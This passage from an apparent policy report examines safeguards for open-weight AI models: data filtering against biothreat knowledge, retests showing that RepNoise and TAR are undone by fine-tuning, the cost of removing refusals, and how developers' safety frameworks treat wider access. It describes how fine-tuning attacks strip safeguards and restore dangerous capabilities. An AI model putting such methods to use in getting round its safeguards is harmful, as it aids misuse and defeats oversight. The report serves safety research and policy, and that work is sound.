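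The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of threat-related scientific text. The models resisted this training throughout its roughly 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, whereas attackers can consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer.

The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly available AI models performing dangerous* (2025) calls filtering over ten times more effective than earlier methods. That figure compares how many training steps each method withstands. A filtered model is not necessarily ten times safer, because someone who can run a few hundred steps can usually run 10,000.

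Filtering also remained effective after benign fine-tuning. Training on Wikipedia articles did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats, but it quickly restored that knowledge in a model protected by circuit breaking.

However, a filtered model can still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right paper may not gain much from the model. But a model with knowledge of the field might be better at finding and combining the right papers, and Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of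 this in large models.

Filtering training data seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were not consistently harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns precise scientific facts from a few documents, while it needs no particular facts to be abusive or comply with a harmful request. They also added false information about biological threats to the training data, but this gave no clear benefit over filtering alone.

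The researchers deliberately kept the models in this study modest. They stopped training once the unfiltered version got half of the WMDP-Bio questions right, and they never turned the models into chat assistants.

### Weaker results in gpt-oss and protein models

OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss, for which Wallace and colleagues found the data filtering ineffective, according to Casper and colleagues. The details of the filter may explain why, but developers rarely publish how much data they removed, which makes filters hard to compare. Casper and colleagues read the evidence as showing that removing a whole scientific field works better than removing a niche topic. They leave open whether filtering can help prevent cyberattacks, since attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

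Filtering is also the usual safeguard for specialised biological models, most of which are open-weight. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested it on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Such models can predict how a mutation will change a protein, which is useful in medicine but could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. The researchers, several from the UK AI Security Institute, trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some with viral proteins in the training data and some without.

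The filter mainly affected predictions for viral proteins. The researchers scored predictions by how well they agreed with laboratory results, where 1 is perfect agreement. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the score on viral proteins by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it. On other proteins the gain was about 0.23 either way. Most of the loss on viral proteins was in a single family, the retroviruses, and predictions for the family that includes influenza hardly got worse.

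Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance, using at most $79 of computing time. In October 2026, the Institute (AISI) described filtering as effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

The cost of recovery rose with model size. At the prices the researchers assume, it was about $1 for 150 million parameters, $14 or $15 for 650 million, and between $47 and $79 for 3 billion. The cost rose at least ninefold with the first increase in size, which was a little over fourfold, and between threefold and sixfold with the second, which was slightly larger. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

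Other work on biological models also describes filtering alone as weak. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that fine-tuning quickly restored excluded knowledge in some cases, and that useful signals about viruses may remain in a filtered model even without fine-tuning. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes filtering as slowing or deterring attackers but not blocking them.

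### How earlier tests overstated durability

Unlearning and tamper-resistant training had also produced impressive results before filtering did. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested two of these defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Xiangyu Qi, the lead author, had also led the 2023 study that removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

One of the defences was RepNoise, which trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful questions into something close to random noise. Its inventors reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The other was TAR, whose inventors tested it against 28 simulated attackers and claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

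Qi and colleagues used the inventors' own published models and stayed within the kinds of attack the inventors said they could withstand. They changed only details of the tests:

| Defence | What changed in the test | Original result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | Training examples in random order, five runs | Low harmfulness after the attack | In two of three settings, the worst run was about as harmful as an unprotected model |
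| TAR | Five runs of each of three attacks | Two attacks failed and one partly worked, reaching about 45% on WMDP-Bio | Every attack exceeded 60% in its best run, close to the unprotected model |
| TAR, first version | Questions in the model's usual chat format, with no fine-tuning | About 25%, the same as guessing | Over 45% |

Switching from the TAR inventors' training software to a widely used public package made the attacks more reliable, and so did small changes to the training settings. The inventors' second version of TAR fixed the problem with the chat format but was oversensitive to ordinary biology questions.

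The original figures were not wrong, since they fell within the range that Qi and colleagues saw across repeated runs. But an attacker can repeat an attack until it works, so security depends on the attacker's most successful run. TAR's main reported result was an average over its 28 attackers, 20 of which used the same basic attack with different settings. An average like this can look good even if one attack reliably succeeds.

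Qi and colleagues also found that the safeguards had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. Training the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its harmful answers. TAR's biology score largely recovered after training on the retain set, which should not have taught the model any of the material it had supposedly forgotten.

Casper and colleagues found that inventors of safeguards often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that the best methods last only several hundred fine-tuning steps when somebody else tests them. This is a reason for caution about filtering too, since the 10,000-step figure comes from the team that built the filter. But there is a better reason to expect filtering to work than there was for the older methods, because a model never trained on the material has no hidden knowledge of it for fine-tuning to recover.

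### Why removing information does not guarantee resistance

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves mathematically that even completely removing information from a model would not guarantee tamper resistance. Domenic Rosati also led the team that invented RepNoise.

They define a model's resistance as the number of training updates an attack needs to bring the model's error on a harmful task down to a target:

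τ = the smallest t for which E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε

Here θₜ is the weights after t updates, L is the error on the attacker's training data, E is the average over random variation in the attack, and ε is the target. A developer would like a certificate, meaning a proof that τ is at least some number for every attack considered. The paper examines whether the developer can calculate that number from the amount of harmful information in the released model.

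Information here means statistical dependence. Filtering removes it completely if the weights are statistically independent of which documents the developer left out, and unlearning does so if the model's internal representations are statistically independent of the right answers.

A model with only two weights, a and b, shows why this is not enough. Given a question x, which is either 1 or −1, the model answers a·b·x. The correct answer to the harmful question is x itself, so the error is

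L = ½(ab − 1)²

and the model is perfect when ab = 1. Suppose the developer releases it with a = 0 and b = 1. It answers 0 to everything and so reveals nothing. But the slope of the error with respect to a is −1, so one ordinary training update of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1, and the model now answers perfectly.

Suppose the developer instead sets both weights to 0. The model again answers 0 to everything and contains no information, but both slopes are now zero, so the same attack never makes progress. A certificate based only on information must give both releases the same number. That number can't exceed one update, because that is all the first release withstands.

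An attacker can often rewrite a large model's weights so that it gives exactly the same answers but learns faster. The information stays the same, so a certificate based on it has to hold for the fastest-learning version the attacker can reach.

Rosati and colleagues tried this kind of rewriting on the models that O'Brien and colleagues published, using 293 updates on biology questions. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly afterwards.

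| Model | Questions used in training | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, with rewritten weights | 69.3% | 54.0% |

They conclude that filtering may offer little or no resistance once rewriting is taken into account, which is too strong for this evidence. On the questions held back from training, the better test of real knowledge, rewriting closed more than half of the gap but not all. The experiment also used only three runs per model and 100 held-back questions, and it ran for far fewer steps than the 10,000 in the original study. It does show that part of filtering's apparent advantage can come from how the weights happen to be written.

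The proof doesn't depend on this experiment. Despite the proof, filtering and unlearning may slow attackers down in practice, and a guarantee may be possible if someone can limit how much progress any permitted attack makes at each update, including after a rewriting. Measurements taken at release would not be enough, because a model's capacity to learn changes as it trains.

### From training steps to a claim about cost

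To use a weight-level safeguard in a safety case, a developer needs a claim such as "restoring the removed capability costs at least X". A number of training steps means little without a price, so the table converts the results into approximate computing costs.

| Safeguard | Model | Training that undid it | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 examples | Under $0.20 |
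| Unlearning or tamper-resistant training | Mostly small open models | Several hundred steps | A few dollars |
| Filtered text | 6.9 billion parameters | Up to 10,000 steps | About $50 |
| Filtered proteins | 3 billion parameters | Up to 1.4 billion tokens | $47 to $79 |

The figure for unlearning assumes that each step costs the same as in the filtering study. The $50 is Maiwald and colleagues' estimate for one fine-tuning run against O'Brien and colleagues' filter. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the cost at about $200, which is closer to the price of all four runs in the original study. Thousands of steps may cost an attacker only tens of dollars on either estimate, as Casper and colleagues also warn.

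These are costs of attacks, so they give an upper bound on X, but the safety case requires a lower bound. A red team that restores a capability for $50 has shown that doing so costs no more than $50. If it spends $100,000 and fails, it has shown only that its own methods didn't work, and someone else may find a cheaper method that does, as happened with RepNoise and TAR.

A developer can still make a narrower claim. Qi and colleagues give the example of household safes, some of which are rated to withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The equivalent claim for a model might be that outside specialists, using a stated list of methods and $100,000 of computing, could not raise its biology score above a stated level. The developer would then have to argue separately that real attackers will not do better.

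At today's prices, the cost of computing would not stop any plausible attacker. The novices in Clymer and colleagues' safety case can spend nearly $30,000, about 600 times the cost of undoing the text filter. One person can also restore the capability and publish the result for everyone else, so undoing a safeguard has to cost more than the best-funded person willing to do that would spend, not just more than a novice could. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars for computing.

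Larger models should cost more to retrain. If the cost rose in proportion to size, undoing a filter on a model with a trillion parameters would cost about $7,000 based on the text study, or $16,000 to $26,000 based on the protein study. This is a long extrapolation, but even these amounts are within the novice's budget.

X also shrinks over time. The forum post uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI that computing performance per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.4 each year. At that rate, for a safeguard to still cost $10,000 to remove in three years, it must cost about $27,000 to remove today. If training methods also keep improving at the estimated rate, it must cost about $740,000 today. The second figure is less reliable because it draws on progress in training models from scratch, which may not carry over to fine-tuning. X also can't exceed the cost of training an equivalent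 model without the safeguard, which is falling too.

Data may be a bigger obstacle than computing. Making the WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. They expect dangerous material to be harder to assemble than the fairly harmless substitute they used. The difficulty varies by field, though, and most of the protein sequences an attacker would need are already public. A dataset, like a model stripped of its safeguards, also has to be made only once. Lack of fine-tuning skill is becoming less of a barrier too, as AI coding agents improve.

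Filtering is probably more valuable when the developer keeps the weights. A host can easily overlook the ten examples that remove refusals, but restoring filtered knowledge might require a customer to upload hundreds of millions of tokens about pathogens, which the host is much more likely to notice. The Wikipedia test suggests that ordinary customers would be unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident. The host could also let approved researchers look up the missing material in a separate database, which would make the filtered model's ability to use supplied text an advantage. Someone who stole the weights would not get the database with them, although they could then fine-tune the model as cheaply as anyone else.

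## Is wider access a change to the system or to its deployment?

A developer with a safety case for a model behind an API may later want to offer fine-tuning or publish the weights, and then has to decide how much of the case it can keep. Published guidance often separates changes to the system from changes to its deployment, but wider access doesn't fit well under either heading. The label matters because a company might treat a deployment change as routine and reuse evidence that no longer applies. It is safer to ask which claims in the safety case the change breaks, whatever it is called.

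### Where published sketches draw the line

Buhl and colleagues discuss later changes that might call for an updated safety case. They give fine-tuning after deployment as an example of a change to the system, and expanding access as an example of a change to the deployment context. But when they sketch a case for an imaginary model, they list access under "system specification", next to architecture, training and safeguards. That heading also covers the deployment set-up, so this is more loose wording than a contradiction, but it leaves developers with two ways to classify wider access.

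*Safety case template for frontier AI* treats the choice between API access and open source as part of the deployment context, along with the choice between a staged and a global launch.

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues draw the line between system and deployment differently. They define an "AI macrosystem" as the AI models plus whatever other software and people the developer needs to run them safely. Their example is OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4, the contractors who review flagged outputs, and the procedures for changing the scope of the deployment. The deployment setting is what the macrosystem interacts with, such as users, online services and physical infrastructure. Under this definition, classifiers and human reviewers are part of the system, just as the weights are.

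Buhl and colleagues' sketch also has a numerical trigger for a new safety case. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and scaffolding, and for further training with up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. Its imaginary model has a trillion parameters and took 10²⁶ operations to train, so the limit is 10²⁵ operations.

Removing refusals takes far less. By a common rule of thumb, training needs about six operations per parameter for each token. A hundred harmful examples of 1,000 tokens each, used five times over, come to 500,000 tokens:

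6 × 10¹² × 500,000 = 3 × 10¹⁸ operations

That is less than one three-millionth of the limit, yet a hundred examples were enough to remove nearly all refusals from the small models in *Safety at One Shot*. The limit makes sense in the sketch, which is an inability argument, because extra computing roughly indicates how much new ability a model might gain. A developer who copied the limit into a safeguard-based argument would miss the most important change, which is the loss of refusals.

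### Why it looks like a deployment change

Publishing a model doesn't change its weights, so test results about what the original model knows are still accurate. Buhl and colleagues also define operational context to include who can access a model and how, so expanding access seems to be a clear case of a change in context.

Engineers in other fields use the same distinction. Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* gives the example of an aircraft that is safe to fly within stated operating limits. If an airline exceeds those limits, the aircraft is unchanged, but the safety claim no longer applies. "Users can reach the model only through the API" is an operating limit of this kind.

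Treating wider access as a change to the deployment is also more practical. If the system counted as new each time it gained a group of customers, the developer would have to keep repeating tests whose results could not have changed.

### Why it looks like a system change

The developer's safety case covered more than the weights. Buhl and colleagues list safeguards as part of the system, and the macrosystem includes the monitoring software and the reviewers. Someone who downloads the weights gets none of these, so they run only one component of the system the developer assessed.

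They may also change that component. Tse and colleagues say that before an open release, developers have to consider a range of possible modified versions instead of a single deployed system. Nobody can test them all, and most don't exist yet.

Uplift includes harm from what other people turn the model into. Arguing that the modified versions are other people's systems therefore doesn't help a developer's safety case, though it is a reasonable point about who is to blame for an attack.

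Releasing weights publicly is more accurately described as a change to the system than to its deployment, but that description can also mislead. It suggests that the only new system to test is the published model without its classifiers, when attackers will use modified versions of that model.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether an AI system may go into use, avoids the dispute by defining the system broadly. Its "configured system" is the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and operating context. Under this definition, every expansion of access changes the system, but so does almost any other change, so calling something a change to the system no longer indicates how serious it is.

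### What depends on the label

Kelly and McDermid, computer scientists at the University of York, based their account of safety case problems partly on discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce. They noted that a small change in how people use a system can seem harmless even though it undermines the safety argument. A model release could go wrong in the same way if a review team classes it as a deployment change and assumes that it is therefore minor. The team might confirm that the weights are unchanged and carry over the red team's results, although none of the published sketches recommends this.

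Established practice in safety engineering gives no support to that reading. Kelly and McDermid work with safety arguments drawn as diagrams. The main claim is at the top, narrower claims support it, and the evidence is at the bottom. Notes at the side give the context in which each claim holds. When something changes, doubt spreads through the diagram in different ways:

- **Changed evidence** casts doubt on the claims that rest on it, then on the claims above those, and so on up to the main claim.
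- **Changed context** casts doubt on the claim it belongs to and on everything below that claim, because the lower parts inherit the context. From each of those, doubt can spread further.

In the 2025 example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, API-only access is part of the context for the main claim. Changing that access therefore puts the entire case in doubt, whereas a flaw in one test would affect only the claims that depend on that test. Treating wider access as a deployment change, if done properly, means reviewing the whole case.

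This first pass is deliberately pessimistic, since it finds everything the change might affect. An engineer then decides which claims the change actually affects. Kelly and McDermid advise writing down the reason for each decision that a claim is unaffected, which would be useful for a model release too. The fact that the weights have not changed justifies keeping a result about what the original model knows, but not a measurement of how long attackers need to get past the classifiers.

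British railway regulations from 1994 left operators to decide when a change mattered, telling them to revise a safety case "whenever it is appropriate". The Ministry of Defence's software standard 00-55 was more specific, saying that once the operational safety case is ready, "any amendments to the deployment" should be examined against its assumptions and objectives. That wording makes no exception for changes that leave the equipment unchanged.

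Safeguards that users can defeat are comparable to a train buzzer described by Kelly and McDermid, which sounds in the cab to warn the driver of danger. The safety argument assumes, perhaps implicitly, that drivers pay attention to the buzzer. If it sounds too often, drivers may start to cancel it by reflex. The train and the buzzer would then be unchanged, but one of the argument's premises would no longer hold, and whoever maintains the safety case has to recognise this.

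A user who trains away a model's refusals also defeats a safeguard that the safety argument relied on, but does so deliberately. The AI developer's job is easier than the railway's in one respect, because the developer chooses when users get the power to remove the safeguards and can do the analysis beforehand, whereas a railway has to notice a gradual change in its drivers' habits.

### Classifying a change by the claims it breaks

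Change impact analysis identifies which claims and evidence in a safety case a proposed change affects. It can be done without first deciding whether the change is to the system or to its deployment. Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, point out that changes to a system's design, operation or environment can all invalidate evidence.

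Recent work on AI takes a similar view. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers robots and other machines that act in the physical world, lists new users and new ways of interacting alongside fine-tuning among the safety-relevant changes that call for impact analysis. A minor change may need only a few targeted tests, while a change to the machine's core behaviour or its exposure to hazards may need a fresh evaluation. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends building the safety case from a hazard analysis, so that each major claim is that the developer has prevented a particular loss. When the system or its context changes, the developer updates the hazard analysis and can see which claims to revise.

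Srivastava offers the most detailed rules. For each piece of evidence, the developer records which parts of the system it depends on and how strongly. When one of those parts changes, a table gives the default response:

| How strongly the evidence depends on the changed part | Small fix | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Re-test | Invalid |
| To a relevant degree | No effect | Review | Re-test |
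| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Re-test" means the developer can't use the evidence for new decisions until it has repeated the test. Until a set deadline, the old result can still support the existing permission to operate, but it can't support an expansion of what the system may do. If the evidence is invalid, the claim it supported becomes unresolved.

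Srivastava illustrates this with an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. A major update to the agent's model invalidates only the evidence that depends critically on the model. That evidence supported the claim that a separate server blocks refunds above a limit, so the claim is unresolved until someone tests it again.

These rules are an untested proposal by an independent researcher, and Srivastava describes the table as illustrative defaults. The rules also don't quite fit access expansions, because the parts that can change include the model, its tools, its data, its controls and its monitoring, but not who has access or in what form. A developer would have to record a public release as a major change to the controls and the monitoring. That gives the right result, since evidence that depends critically on either becomes invalid.

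A harder problem is that the method finds only recorded dependencies. Srivastava partly allows for this by requiring a re-test after any change bigger than a small fix when a piece of evidence has no recorded dependencies. But suppose a developer records that its red-team results depend on the model and the classifiers, and forgets that they also depend on users being unable to fine-tune. When it opens a fine-tuning service, the rules will show no effect on those results. Kelly and McDermid found the same weakness in older industries, where many safety cases had unstated assumptions. For AI, the best protection is probably to record, for every test, what the testers assumed users could do.

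### Four ways to widen access

The table applies this approach to four access expansions, each starting from an API whose safety case rests on safeguards. The labels follow from the examples Buhl and colleagues give.

| Access expansion | Label | What loses support | What the developer has to redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More users on the same API | Deployment | The estimate of how many people will attempt an attack | The risk calculation |
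| Hosted fine-tuning for vetted customers | Both | The match between tested and real safeguards | The safeguard tests, on tuned copies |
| Weights for one partner | Deployment | The claim that the weights are secure; the developer's sole control over corrections | The security assessment, plus a separate argument for the partner's copy |
| Public weights | Deployment | Nearly every claim about safeguards | The main argument |

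Three of the four have the same label, but the work they require ranges from redoing a calculation to replacing the argument. A developer can therefore infer very little from the label about what to do next.

Adding users to the same API is the clearest example of a deployment change. The tests of the safeguards still apply, but the risk can rise. In the earlier invented example, 50 attackers a year used the hosted assistant, and the uplift was 0.04 successful attacks a year against a limit of 0.1. Each attacker therefore added 0.0008, so the uplift would reach the limit at 125 attackers a year.

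Several small expansions can together push the number of attackers past the limit. If the number grows by 20% with each expansion, five expansions take it from 50 to 124, just within the limit, and a sixth takes it to 149. Srivastava acknowledges that the R-BED rules don't account for many small changes adding up and advises organisations to set a cumulative limit. For an API, that could be a number of users above which the developer must recalculate the risk. The developer must also reassess how much bans hinder attackers if new users face weaker identity checks.

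**Hosted fine-tuning for vetted customers** changes both the system and its deployment, because new people get access and use it to make new versions of the model. Vetting supports the assumption that customers will follow the terms of service, but it doesn't support the claim that the safeguards in use match the ones the red team tested, because honest customers can weaken refusals by accident.

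The rest of the argument may still stand. Kelly and McDermid describe a nuclear reactor's trip system that has to respond within five seconds. A calculation and a test both supported the claim that it would. When engineers found a flaw in the software behind the calculation, the test still supported the claim, though the argument was weaker. Similarly, classifiers and bans still limit the risk when refusals are in doubt. The comparison makes the AI developers' position look slightly stronger than it is, because Karne found that classifiers tend to miss the same requests that get past refusals.

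**Weights for one partner.** If the partner is a cloud company that runs the model for the public behind the same classifiers, users would notice no difference, but the developer would depend on the partner to keep the safeguards on, protect the weights and shut the model down when asked. A partner that runs the model for its own staff has different users and perhaps different safeguards, so its copy needs a separate safety argument.

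In both situations, the original safety case holds only while the weights stay where they are. The developer's evidence about its own security doesn't cover the partner's. Sharing the weights with only one partner helps, but less than it may appear. Srivastava warns that capping exposure limits the scale of harm but doesn't block the route to it.

The invented example shows why the length of the arrangement matters. Uplift is 0.04 while the weights are secure and 0.99 once a stripped copy is in circulation. Suppose there is a 6% chance each year that the partner's copy leaks, and that any leak happens at the start of the year. Expected uplift is then:

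- Year 1: 0.94 × 0.04 + 0.06 × 0.99 ≈ 0.10, just under the limit
- Year 2: 0.88 × 0.04 + 0.12 × 0.99 ≈ 0.15, well over it

The risk rose in the second year, even though the partner's security was no worse, because a leak is permanent and the chance that one has already happened keeps growing. A developer that approves such an arrangement based on one year's risk could later find that it should never have agreed.

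A developer that releases a model's weights publicly loses nearly every claim about safeguards, along with the usual ways of keeping a safety case up to date. Buhl and colleagues want developers to track how often refusals work after deployment and to update the case when a new jailbreak appears. *Safety case template for frontier AI* requires a written procedure for revising the case and another for taking the model offline quickly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a pattern for systems that keep changing, in which the developer compares each version's safety with that of the previous version and relies on being able to roll back an update.

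All of these assume that the developer can still see how people use the model and respond. A developer that gets the impact analysis wrong may have a chance to correct it for the other three expansions, but for this one it has to get the analysis right beforehand.

### Release mode as a reason to test again

In their November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues tell developers to re-test the affected components after any material change in training data, post-training methods, architecture, tool use and agent capabilities, or release mode, rather than simply rely on earlier safety assessments. Release mode is on the same list as changes to the model itself, even though publishing a model need not alter its weights.

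They require new tests even though they accept that a release changes the deployment rather than the system. They set risk thresholds that include the deployment environment as a separate factor from the model's capabilities, and they note that a change in the environment can greatly alter the risk even when the capabilities stay the same.

The whole framework also resembles the claim-by-claim approach. Tse and colleagues started from an existing risk framework, written largely for developers that control how people use their models. They identified measures that depend on that control and adapted them for open weights. These measures included identity checks, API filters and oversight of where customers deploy a model.

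The re-testing rule leaves some gaps, partly because Tse and colleagues don't define a "material" change. The rule also refers to "affected components", so a developer releasing a model could argue that no component has changed and nothing needs re-testing. Their separate call for worst-case fine-tuning tests before an open release closes most of that loophole. It is less clear whether a new hosted fine-tuning service would count as a change in release mode, since the framework is about open weights. The framework is also voluntary, and one of the two organisations behind it is a developer to which it would apply.

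Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in steps, first to vetted security partners, then to a broader group and API customers, and finally to the public as open weights. Read strictly, the rule would call for new tests at each step. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI finished its safety evaluations before it published the weights, but they don't describe a separate round of tests for each step.

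## What do company safety frameworks and laws require before access is widened?

OpenAI's safety policy names fine-tuning access and the release of weights as possible reasons to reassess a model. Under Google DeepMind's policy and the American laws, the need for an assessment depends more on whether the model is new or has changed. With such rules, a developer may be able to publish an old model's weights without a new assessment, and someone who removes the model's refusals usually has no duties to a regulator.

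A frontier safety framework sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what its developer will do when a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such frameworks, from companies that include Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. None of the twelve is from a Chinese company, although Concordia AI and Z.AI have since published a framework that treats a change in how a model is released as a reason to test it again. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions were turning some practices into law. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company frameworks served as a foundation for the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

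### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company writes a Capabilities Report on what a model can do and, if the model is dangerous enough, a Safeguards Report on how it will prevent misuse. The framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. OpenAI's examples include "enabling finetuning, releasing weights, or significant new features", if either report no longer reasonably applies after the change.

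This is close to asking which claims a change invalidates, but OpenAI decides whether the old reports still apply. The Safety Advisory Group rules on unclear cases, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final deployment decision. OpenAI also expects most deployments to need few new safeguards and little new stress-testing, because it can reuse what it already has. For a new fine-tuning service, this reuse is reasonable for account bans but not for refusals.

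OpenAI tests a model's capabilities with its safeguards largely off. Its testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, give it the best available tools, and match their effort to the access attackers will have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". They assess the safeguards separately. OpenAI used to repeat the capability tests on the model with its safeguards on, but now calls that approach flawed.

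Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service can also teach a model new skills, so the principle of matching tests to access should require testing fine-tuned versions of the model for this kind of access too. OpenAI's example, however, mentions only released weights.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall that OpenAI had updated its framework, but he objected that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). He called this a quiet reduction in the company's commitments. In the 2023 beta version, OpenAI had noted that fine-tuning might better draw out a model's capabilities.

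Adler's objection has some merit for models whose weights stay with the company. A footnote in the 2025 version exempts most models that OpenAI fine-tunes itself, if the original model was below the High threshold and there is no reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. The exemption makes sense where OpenAI relies on an inability argument, because that argument does not depend on refusals. The footnote does not cover models that are safe only because of their safeguards, for which an exemption would be unjustified.

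OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds are the same for hosted and open models, but OpenAI would find it very hard to publish the weights of a model that reaches High without breaking its own rules. To show that malicious users can't use the model to do severe harm, OpenAI can claim that they can't get the dangerous capability out of it, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Publishing the weights rules out monitoring and trusted access, so the argument would have to rest entirely on safeguards built into the weights. Models that reach High also need security controls that strictly limit access to them.

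OpenAI allows itself to lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly and remain more protective than the rival. The last condition would presumably stop OpenAI from responding to an open release with one of its own, since its model would be no better protected than the rival's.

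The framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI appears not to have replaced it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised in August to revise it, mainly because of risks that arise while the company trains and tests models internally. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for training runs that the company was still preparing.

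### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Google assesses a later version only if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" that could undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risks. The rule does not mention new fine-tuning services or the release of weights.

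Google looks at a model version's origin, size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks to decide whether it has become more capable. A copy that no longer refuses harmful requests can match the original on all of these.

Google DeepMind (2025) sets stricter rules for models that reach either of two types of capability level. Critical Capability Levels concern severe harm, and Tracked Capability Levels, added in an April 2026 update, concern significant harm at lower levels of capability. Before externally deploying a model that has reached either level for misuse, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable, taking into account how wide the deployment is. It also makes a safety case if the model has reached a critical level. Publishing such a model's weights would probably count as a new, much wider deployment, so Google would have to reassess the risk.

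A model below both levels counts as safe to deploy with no further review. Google makes this judgement about the model without mitigations, so in principle it should also hold for open weights, provided the original testers allowed for what outsiders could do by fine-tuning. Google DeepMind says its tests try to reflect the systems people are likely to build with the model, using suitable scaffolding, extra computing and "other augmentations". A developer planning an API product might reasonably leave an expensive fine-tuning attack out of that list, and the reassessment rule would not then prompt a new test before the weights are released.

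Google applies the same thresholds to models with open weights, but it may relax its security requirements for them. A model at a critical level normally needs a recommended degree of protection against theft. Google may accept less if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks", but it gives no method for making that comparison.

This exemption applies only to security. Google must still reduce the remaining misuse risk to an acceptable level, and it acknowledges that a release may let people remove any safeguards trained into the model or deployed with it. The most likely way to meet this requirement would be a marginal-risk argument, since Google may take into account that other public models are equally capable and have weaker protections.

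### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should make a strong argument that users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights".

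A hosted fine-tuning service is a product, so this wording could cover it. Deliberately publishing the weights is neither product use nor theft, so the wording leaves it out. This makes little difference to Anthropic, which does not publish Claude's weights, but it is an odd gap in advice for an industry where many companies publish theirs.

Anthropic sets its thresholds by what AI systems can do, then asks whether the safeguards are good enough. Its plan for these weapons includes classifiers but allows exemptions for trusted users. Exempting these users also widens access, though much less than giving them the weights would.

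Anthropic does not promise to follow its recommendations for the industry if other developers don't. According to GovAI, earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The February 2026 version changed that commitment. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development.

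Meta's framework has mattered more for open weights, because Meta has published the weights of some of its most advanced models. In the early 2025 version, Meta committed not to release a model it rated as high risk until mitigations had reduced the risk. But *Beyond the Binary* reports that Meta then released its most advanced models openly without any public assessment against the framework, which did not require Meta to publish one. Outsiders therefore could not check whether Meta had applied the rule.

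The table compares the three policies with the most recent texts.

| Framework | Wider access | How the developer judges capability | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "enabling finetuning, releasing weights" can trigger a new assessment | With almost no refusals, and with fine-tuning if the weights will be public | Same thresholds; a High model would be very hard to publish |
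| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | New assessment if capability rises; separate review of deployments at a danger level | Without mitigations | Same thresholds; security can be relaxed if benefits "outweigh the risks" |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Recommended safety argument covers "product surfaces" and stolen weights | By what the AI system can do, with a separate argument about safeguards | Thresholds do not depend on how a model is released |

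### The European Union

This section describes legal rules adopted by the end of 2025, and later amendments may have changed some details.

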